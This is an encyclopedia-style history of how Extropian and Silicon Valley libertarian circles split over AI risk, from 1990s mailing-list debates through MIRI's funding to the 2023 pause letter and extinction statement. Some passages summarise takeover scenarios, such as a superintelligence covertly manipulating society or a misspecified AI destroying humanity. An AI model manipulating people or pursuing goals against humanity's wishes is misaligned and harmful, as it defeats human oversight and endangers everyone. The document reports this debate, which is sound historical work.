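# Techno-optimists and AI risk: how Silicon Valley's libertarians divided, and the break of 2023

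## Silicon Valley libertarianism and the Extropians

Silicon Valley libertarianism is a loose set of views among American technology founders, programmers, investors and writers that combines distrust of government with great confidence in technology. In the 1990s, some of its most adventurous adherents, who called themselves Extropians, looked forward to machines far more intelligent than people and debated them on a mailing list. Part of that circle later concluded that such machines would probably kill everyone and asked governments to restrict their developers. Others in the circle came to believe that these restrictions would be more dangerous than the machines. The dispute became public in 2023.

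### The basic ideas

Libertarians believe that state power should be small and that the state should mostly leave people to deal with one another voluntarily. In *Privately Produced Law*, the law student Tom W. Bell (1991) showed two ways of reaching that view by comparing two theorists who both wanted private courts. Murray Rothbard thought such courts would have to follow a code that forbids aggression against anyone's person or property, because reason shows that code to be right. David Friedman predicted that a market in law would tend to protect individual rights, because people will pay more to be left alone than others will pay to push them around. Rothbard therefore defended liberty as a right, while Friedman defended it on the grounds that it works, a claim that can turn out to be false in a particular case.

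Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) finds the word in the biologist Julian Huxley's writing from 1957 and credits the Extropians' founder, Max More, with its first modern definition.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for expecting one to arrive abruptly in 1965, in a passage Bostrom quotes. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The singularity is the expected moment when machines smarter than humans make technical change too fast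 to foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Transhumanists never agreed on this, and some expected no sudden break.

People worried about AI also use the terms "alignment" and "existential risk". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Extropians were arguing about both by the mid-1990s, though they mostly used other terms.

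### Max More's movement

More was born Max O'Connor in Bristol, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Bell, who also wrote under the name Tom Morrow, and in 1988 they started a magazine called *Extropy*, a name they coined as the opposite of entropy. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the computer scientist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede human beings.

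The movement was tiny. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*, Jim McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. In a comment on the newsletter *Roots of Progress*, Max More recalls two graduate students with no money, working before Silicon Valley gave millions to the organisations that grew out of their movement. The investor Peter Thiel was among the later donors.

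*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five commitments. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and removing political as well as biological limits. Self-Transformation meant improving oneself through reason and experiment. Dynamic Optimism meant acting on positive expectations while avoiding both blind faith and "stagnant pessimism". Under Intelligent Technology, people would use science to overcome natural limits and would eventually merge with their machines. The fifth commitment, Spontaneous Order, was the main political one.

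Spontaneous order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that useful patterns, such as prices, customs and languages, can arise from many people's separate choices without anyone designing them. More drew the usual libertarian conclusion that, because prices reflect more information than any person or organisation could collect, no group of experts can understand and control an economy, and nobody should give experts the power to try. He recommended Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* alongside books by Moravec on robots and Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom.

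Both sides of the later quarrel could find their own views in this document. It scorns environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions" and prefers rapid progress to stagnation. It also favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but does not suggest who should be responsible for ensuring it.

More was sure that the state should not decide which medicines people could take. In *Live Freely, Live Longer*, More (1995) attacked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines, for the deaths caused by its delays. For ten years after 1962, he wrote, the agency approved none of the new drugs for high blood pressure that Europeans could get, and its delay over beta blockers may have caused 10,000 deaths a year. He blamed the regulators' incentives. An official who approves a harmful drug is held responsible, but one who delays a good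 drug faces no consequences, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. More wanted to replace prior approval with liability in the courts and let individuals choose their own risks.

More's case for self-experimentation is a strong argument about medicines, and people who oppose AI regulation still use arguments of the same form. But it depends on the fact that the person who takes the pill bears most of the danger, so it doesn't extend to a machine that might kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk.

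Bell went further than More, who had complained about one agency, and asked why the state should make law at all. He proposed polycentric law, in which private legal systems compete for customers. One of his models came from Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten to twelve people pledged themselves for each other's good behaviour and paid the fines of any member who broke the law. Each group therefore had a reason to watch its members and expel those who kept offending, and nobody would deal with a man who had no such backing. Bell's modern example was commercial arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association alone took 52,520 filings in 1989. He acknowledged William Landes and Richard Posner's economic objection that private judges depend on state courts to enforce their rulings, but he thought others had answered it.

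Members of the list discussed all this with approval, though they did not always reach the expected conclusion. In *Re: Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) noted that a market in law need not produce a libertarian society. If a large majority despises some liberty, its supporters may not be able to afford to live under a law that protects it.

Other members wanted to leave existing countries. *Extropy* printed plans for colonising the ocean, and McClellan heard of a floating free state made from old oil tankers. In *SOC/LAW*, a message to the list, Morrow (1998) named the Mascarene plateau as a possible site. He believed that this stretch of shallow water in the Indian Ocean lay partly outside any country's economic zone.

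More's politics softened with time. In September 1996 he told the list, in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, that Self-Ownership would replace Spontaneous Order as the fifth principle, which moved the emphasis from how well markets work to what people have a right to. Bostrom reports that More later settled on "open society" and distanced himself from the libertarian label.

### The mailing list and the danger from AI

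The mailing list mattered more than the institute. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, first covered about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Contributors included Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientists Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, Finney, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI. The table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy* gives a fair idea of their interests: Hanson on betting markets as a way to reach honest consensus, Finney on electronic cash, and Szabo on contracts that software could carry out.

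In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces cryptocurrency, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation) and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky back to this list. Some critics treat them all as one ideology. But subscribers to the list did not have to commit to anything. Bostrom remembers it as a hangout for people who liked futuristic ideas and were not necessarily joiners. In 1998 he co-founded a separate transhumanist association meant to cover the whole political spectrum.

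In September 1996 one member proposed that a machine a million times faster than a human brain could sway a society's opinions by subtle suggestion while appearing perfectly decent. He thought a single malicious one could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, accepted that a superintelligence could have such power but doubted that it would want to destroy humanity. It would have many projects, and would get further with most of them by cooperating with human civilisation than by destroying it. Any taste for destruction would therefore fade, much as bloodlust in most people gives way to wanting money or company. "Perhaps I'm being an ostrich about this," he added, and asked for counterarguments. An obvious one is that he assumed humans would remain useful to the machine.

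Two years later, Bostrom questioned whether a very intelligent machine would be good. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," he wrote. A mind might recognise what is good but have no desire to act on it. He argued that its builders should therefore give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for.

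Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that nobody could foresee the effects of giving so powerful a mind a fixed value. A machine told to preserve humans, with a clumsy definition of "human", might keep people alive forever in a condition they could neither improve nor escape. He wanted the machine to look for the correct answers in ethics rather than start from its makers' guesses. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure that the machine was kind to people. He also did not want delay. He called the singularity a "three-billion-ton truck" and said that anyone who tried to slow it down would only get run over.

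Bostrom's position and half of Yudkowsky's are close to what people now call alignment. Yudkowsky's warning that a powerful machine might carry out a badly stated wish to the letter became a standard part of the case for worry. His hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out morality on its own has lasted less well.

Yudkowsky explained his hurry in September 1998 in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a reply to a member called den Otter. Den Otter wanted enhanced humans to become the first superintelligences, ahead of any AI, and urged transhumanists to get rich and build the laboratory themselves. Yudkowsky wrote, "I trust humans even less than I trust AIs." He also argued that enhancing brains would take at least a decade and that the world might not last that long, because he expected either a singularity or a war fought with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology.

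Yudkowsky later changed his mind completely, but More did not, and they took opposite sides in an online debate in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More stressed that everyone alive is dying of age and that advanced AI could help. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for their atoms, an argument that would also have answered Forste.

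The participants in these exchanges of the 1990s argued about what to build and who should build it first, and nobody asked for a law. In 2000 an outsider, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote that humanity should "relinquish" robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous to develop. *Live from Extro 5* (2001), a report on the Extropians' conference in the libertarian magazine Reason, judged that nothing could annoy the Extropians more than Joy's proposal.

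### How libertarian was Silicon Valley?

A few hundred subscribers to a mailing list don't represent an industry. The best evidence on its founders comes from a survey by Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives, randomly sampled from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They got 691 replies, a response rate of 16%, and dropped 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of those who answered were millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

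The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 against 9% for Donald Trump. On tax and spending they were well to the left of libertarians: 76% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. On regulation they resembled Republican donors. Some 82% thought it too hard to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70% opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company.

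One question asked people to choose among four combinations of views:

| | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Don't regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

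The bottom row is the libertarian one, at least in economics, and about a fifth of the founders chose it. When asked directly, a similar share of founders, 23.5%, agreed that they would like a society where "government does nothing except provide national defense and police protection". Broockman and colleagues describe this as unusually low. It is below the 68.4% of Republican donors who agreed, but above the 5.1% of Democratic donors. The statement is also an odd test of libertarianism, since 43.8% of ordinary Democrats agreed with it, and it is so extreme that a moderate libertarian could reasonably say no.

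The survey suggests that many founders believe in markets in general and not only in their own, though it does not rule out self-interest as a reason for their dislike of regulation. Half the respondents judged whether Uber may fairly raise fares when demand is high, and the other half judged whether florists may fairly raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's increases and 96% of the florists', while most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists' increases unfair. The gap between founders and Democrats over regulation was also about as wide for banks, health insurers and oil companies as for drones and self-driving cars. Computer science students at Stanford leaned the same way as the founders, with 57% choosing redistribution without tight regulation, against 39% of biology students.

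The survey covered founders and chief executives but not the investors who later did much of the arguing, and it underrepresented companies that had closed. Its main limitation is that it dates from 2017, before the public fight over AI and before part of the industry allied itself with Trump's second administration, so it cannot show what founders think now.

Still, "Silicon Valley libertarians" is a poor name for the industry as a whole, because the typical founder in 2017 wanted high taxes, public healthcare and light regulation. This mix of views also helps explain how an argument against AI rules could spread far beyond libertarians. A founder who firmly supported universal healthcare might well agree that regulators do more harm than good.

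The phrase here means a much smaller group: people who believed the state should be small and who took part in the technology world's mailing lists, conferences, companies and funds, whether or not they lived in California. The group includes More and Bell but not Bostrom, although he spent years on the Extropians list.

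## Shared institutions and early disagreements, 2000 to 2022

On New Year's Day 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, posted *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians list. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. The founders wanted to bring the singularity closer by building a superintelligence themselves. Yudkowsky later said he would have accepted any superintelligence, built by any method that worked.

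According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders of the institute now called MIRI wrote on early tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In 2000 he had only begun to ask what that would require.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

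Yudkowsky described his change of mind in essays from 2008, collected on the site Read the Sequences. When he was young, he noticed that a chimpanzee could not understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about when two people should cooperate. He concluded that ethics depends on intelligence, and that a superintelligence would therefore have superior ethics.

In 1997 he turned the hunch into an argument, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. If it has one, people have failed to agree on what it is, so somebody should build a machine clever enough to find it, for a gain of G. The expected gain from building the machine is p × G + (1 − p) × 0, which is positive however small p is. If the machine would wipe out humanity, he argued, then either that was right, or nothing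 was right and building the machine could not be wrong.

The mistake is in G, because Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Without that assumption, G may be negative, because a machine could understand what people mean by "right" and still do something else. Bostrom had made much the same point to the Extropians in 1998.

Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls thinking in 2000 that some people, probably including Atkins, would rather not die even if life had no meaning. On Yudkowsky's premises this preference carried no weight, but people who held it had a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wishes. He therefore decided to give the machine a fallback morality in case pure logic didn't supply one. He thought of this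 as a small fix, but it required him to work out in a programmer's terms how to put a morality into a machine, a problem he had until then left for the machine to solve.

Yudkowsky gave up the underlying belief in about 2002, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he credits a science-fiction story he never finished. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the story needed a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thought. He realised that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. A superintelligence would be a very powerful one, with a model that predicts the result of each action and a "utility function" that scores the results. However good the model, a programmer could give the machine any utility function, and it would steer towards whatever scored highest. He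 then saw that his own design would have killed everyone and turned all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A reader called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, and that the formula's simplicity is a poor reason to build a machine around it. Yudkowsky agreed that humans, at least, don't maximise one. The objection limits the argument, but Yudkowsky's old belief is still wrong if even one possible kind of superintelligence could have any goal. Because the argument is about what is possible, it can't establish how likely engineers are to build a dangerous kind.

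In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He had also warmed to enhancing human brains, which in 1998 he had dismissed as too slow. That December he wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue it, if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the FDA.

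These essays are a memoir, and Yudkowsky warns in them that he is unsure of the order of events and even the year. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. The part about Atkins rests on Yudkowsky's memory alone, but documents from the time support the outline. His 1998 messages express the old belief, and in June 2001 he published a paper that treats a badly built AI as a threat to human survival.

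### The case against regulation in 2001

Yudkowsky had changed his view of AI but not of the state. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he opposed both regulating AI and giving it up.

He expected legislators to choose whichever rules sounded most plausible, and he thought those would be wrong. Every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" feature, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against robots harming people. Such rules were meant to restrain an AI that wanted to rebel, whereas he wanted to build one that had no such wish. He also thought a court could not check compliance, since a law could force programmers to write code that looked well organised without making them understand what good organisation is. He added an ethical objection that any Extropian would have recognised. "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working, he wrote, as soon as someone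 else says the same thing.

Yudkowsky was harsher about Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. Joy kept writing that "we" must give them up, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He wanted to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons first, as a test case. He argued that a ban on AI would hand the lead to the countries and factions that ignored it, which would probably care less about safety. He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing which technology should come first and speeding it up. He chose Friendly AI because a trustworthy AI could help people handle nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

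Yudkowsky argued that as computers become more powerful, people need less genius to build an AI but just as much to make it friendly. Better hardware therefore makes it more likely that someone will carelessly build an AI that isn't friendly. That would be a reason to limit hardware if anyone could, but he thought nobody could. His case against restriction thus depended heavily on what he believed governments were able to do, and he could reverse it if he changed his mind about that.

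In 2008, while debating Robin Hanson on how abruptly AI would arrive, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that responsible builders would not program an AI to value libertarianism, socialism or any other list of things they favoured. For many years he also did not look to the state to slow AI. In a 2016 interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers.

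### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Peter Thiel became a donor. Thiel, a libertarian who had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, worried that technical progress had slowed. That winter he matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000. According to Live Forever Club's directory entry *Thiel Foundation*, he joined the advisory board and in 2007 provided half of another matching fund of $400,000.

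The best source for the total is MIRI's own list of donors, *Top Contributors*, which lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The version that MIRI published in November 2021 includes the foundation among "past" contributors, who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Practically all of Thiel's money therefore came in the institute's first fifteen years.

The institute reached the public mainly through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford in May 2006 with Thiel's support. The first speakers included Max More, Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wanted people to hold back from some of the technologies the others were promoting. Investors, programmers and philosophers who would later disagree about AI met there as part of one small scene. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was attracting his own following with essays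 on clear thinking for Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, the site around which the rationalists gathered.

At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, and soon afterward it renamed itself MIRI. It cut back its public events and turned to mathematical research on how to make an AI's goals reliable. By 2015 it had dropped its founders' plan to build an AI, and its director, Nate Soares, described its work as removing technical obstacles to beneficial AI.

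### Safety first, or first past the post?

People inside this circle disagreed about the new approach long before politicians took any interest. The clearest exchange is between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Shane Legg, under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Legg thought it risky to try to solve friendliness before building the machine. He argued that someone without a concrete design would probably miss important problems, and that friendliness would take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build. Because the institute was a small group attempting a harder version of the task with fewer methods, he expected somebody else to build powerful AI first and thought the institute's work would probably make no difference.

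Yudkowsky answered that requiring an AI to be friendly ruled out most designs from the start, so engineers could not simply add friendliness to a finished AI. He had noticed AI researchers pressing ahead without understanding even the basic problems, each with the excuse that someone else would otherwise take the prize. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, wrote that there is no benefit in carrying out a plan sooner if it isn't known to lead to a good outcome.

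Both sides had a good point. Legg was right that a cautious group that finishes second may protect nobody. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, they all hurry. In 2001 Yudkowsky had suggested that informal pressure among researchers could prevent this. By 2008 he no longer had much faith in the researchers and had no alternative to propose.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had been the institute's director of research, attacked the premise instead. In 2001 he had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he rejected the institute's claim that advanced AI would very probably end the human race unless someone first proved a design safe. He accepted that AI might be an existential risk, but complained that he had at least skimmed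 everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the stronger claim, so a critic had to construct one before criticising it.

Two years later Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he did not plan to recommend the institute. Karnofsky was a founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to effective altruists. He argued, among other things, that the institute had neglected the possibility that engineers might build AI as a tool that answers questions and leaves the acting to people. He also doubted that the institute could do the task it had set itself.

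### DeepMind, Musk and OpenAI

Legg followed his own advice in 2010, when he founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, which Wired excerpted, Legg and Hassabis came to the 2010 Summit, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, and Thiel invested $2.25 million. That was more than all of his foundation's recorded gifts to the institute combined. The story comes from recollections gathered long afterwards, but Altman endorsed part of it in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funded.

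Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind, and said in 2014 that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on them. Google bought DeepMind in January of that year. In August, Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* to his followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that there should perhaps be some national or international regulatory oversight. Early in 2015, he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research after it and MIRI had organised a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. These statements and gifts were recorded at the time, but the best-known episode comes from a later account. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page of Google had called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds.

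Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was also alarmed. In blog posts in early 2015 he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and said that governments should regulate it. In May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through a lawsuit.

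Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory that would work for humanity as a whole. Thiel was among the backers, who together pledged $1 billion.

The email makes the same argument as Yudkowsky's 2001 paper, that nobody can stop AI, so the people who understand the danger should build it before less careful people do. By 2015 Yudkowsky had abandoned that conclusion but still accepted the premise. Musk and Altman, who both went on to run AI companies, were calling for regulation in 2014 and 2015, while a year later Yudkowsky still doubted that a law could achieve much.

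### New donors

MIRI continued to raise enough money after Thiel stopped giving. Soares (2015) reported on the effective altruists' online forum that MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser, its largest up to then, raised $631,957 from 263 donors. MIRI's largest named donor came to be Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky had helped to create and then led. He had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020.

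These were the biggest donors on MIRI's list in November 2021:

| Donor | Total given | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | Effective altruist foundation |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Peter Thiel's charity |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | Charity for work on existential risk |
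| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | Developer of Skype |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | Developer of the currencies Ripple and Stellar |

The table leaves out people who wanted to remain anonymous. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which seems to rank the largest contributors by size, lists an anonymous Ethereum investor first, above Open Philanthropy. The investor gave in 2018 and 2021. Effective altruists therefore only partly took over from the libertarians. They became the most important institutional supporters, but much of the new money came from cryptocurrency, which the Extropians had helped to invent and which still had a strong libertarian following.

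Effective altruists also funded the laboratories. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded a rival, Anthropic, and presented it as a safety company. Its founding showed that people who agreed about the danger of AI could still disagree about who should be trusted to build it. Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that pursuing his own vision was more productive than arguing with someone else's. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, also donated to MIRI until his businesses collapsed that November.

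### "Death with Dignity"

MIRI had become more pessimistic. Yudkowsky had favoured openness in 2001, but in 2018 the institute stopped publishing most of its research by default, for fear of helping careless developers. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with more dignity.

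Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, meaning the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying. Doubling the odds earns one unit, or bit, so going from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts for as much as going from 1:2 to 1:1. Yet in a world of 8 billion people, the first change saves about 8 million lives in expectation and the second about 1.3 billion. The measure gives people a reason to keep working even when they think success is very unlikely. Yudkowsky also warned that people who can't bear the real odds may pretend that one lucky assumption is true, then add another, and end up with plans that only make sense in an imaginary world. He was particularly worried that they would talk themselves into doing something unethical.

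Readers could take the post as a joke because of its date, and at the end Yudkowsky teasingly allowed that reading. But in June he published a long, serious list of reasons to expect disaster.

Thiel took the post "Death with Dignity" seriously. In a speech to the Oxford Union in January 2023, he recalled an institute that had wanted to build the most important technology in history and make it friendly. He said he realised around 2015 that its members were no longer working very hard on building AI and had become pessimistic about it. In his view, they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites, and the post confirmed it.

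MIRI's history supports his account of the change of direction, which was well under way by 2013, but his dates fit less well. His foundation had stopped donating before 2015, so either he lost confidence earlier than he remembered or he stopped giving for some other reason. In December 2015, after the disillusionment he described, he backed OpenAI, whose founders were citing the same danger.

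## How the dispute became public in 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot. It had 100 million monthly users within three months, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman*. Legislators, newspapers and large investors now took an interest in questions that a small scene had argued over on mailing lists and at conferences. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, and eight days later people who feared such systems asked for a halt.

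### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in 2015, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the main developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. Work on existing systems could continue.

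The signatories also wanted permanent institutions: regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of large stocks of computing power, a system of audits and certificates, and legal liability for harm. In 1995 More had proposed replacing a regulator's prior approval with liability, but the signatories wanted both.

The signatories' two main reasons were that the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand or reliably control, and that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit the growth in computing power, and the signatories replied that this point had arrived.

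Akhil (2023) announced the letter in the institute's newsletter and named the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Musk among the signatories. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures. Anyone could sign online, so the total is better evidence of publicity than of expert opinion. Musk's signature was awkward because he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier the same month.

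The most obvious objection to a pause was that other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered on 31 March that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by being first to build a system they can't control. As a precedent, it cited biologists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA before their 1975 conference at Asilomar. But the institute conceded that the necessary work would take longer than six months, which weakens its first answer, because the objection would apply again to a longer pause.

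Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training a GPT-5. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against a pause in a public broadcast. No major laboratory agreed to one. When the six months ended, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and in October it joined the campaign group Encode Justice in asking for new American laws. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) still described the race as out of control and unregulated a year after the letter appeared.

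### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the signatories were asking for too little. He explained why in Time magazine on 29 March, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He argued that making a superhuman intelligence safe, only in the sense that it would not kill literally everyone, could easily take thirty years. Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, he argued, but nobody would survive the first serious failure in this case to learn from it.

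He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters on which companies train their models and track every sale of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips inside them. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He would have liked to exempt AI systems that work only on biology, but he was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated the agreement.

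The passage on enforcement in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time essay attracted the most attention. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, other states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike and should fear war less than a breach of the ban. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs.

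Yudkowsky had argued against such a ban in 2001, but he now had a reply to each of his old objections. Humanity was still divided, so he suggested that the United States start by showing China it was not seeking an advantage. If anyone ignored the ban to get ahead, he wrote, states could bomb their data centres. Hardware had also become easier to limit than he once believed, because by 2023 the strongest models required thousands of specialised chips in one place, and a government can find those far more easily than a programmer with a clever idea. He still didn't expect to succeed, and wrote that he would regard such a policy as a miracle.

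A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing. The article divided effective altruists, many of whom shared Yudkowsky's fear. Some of his defenders compared the plan to enforcing a treaty against biological weapons, with diplomacy and sanctions coming well before any attack. They added that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither strike had started a war. Critics answered that China, unlike Iraq and Syria, has nuclear weapons. Others worried that the article would discredit the whole field and alienate people at AI companies who were sympathetic to safety work.

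Much of this disagreement came from different estimates of how likely AI was to kill everyone. If humanity will almost certainly die without a ban, a plan that adds a substantial risk of nuclear war may still save lives on balance. One critic, who was also frightened of AI, called the plan insane because he put the probability below 20%.

Libertarians had further reason to be alarmed because Yudkowsky, who came from their circle, was now asking for a worldwide prohibition backed by military force. People who had worried that concern about AI would lead to a demand for enormous state power could now cite him as an example.

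### One sentence in May

On 16 May Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at publication.

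The signatories included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Shane Legg also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. Bill McKibben, who had urged restraint at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, signed too.

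The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, wanted to make it easier for people to admit to this fear and see how many others shared it. A single sentence suited that purpose, since people could agree that AI might cause extinction without agreeing on what to do. The statement contained no request for a pause, a licence or a treaty. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the danger required as much international effort as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war, but the signatories had not committed themselves to that.

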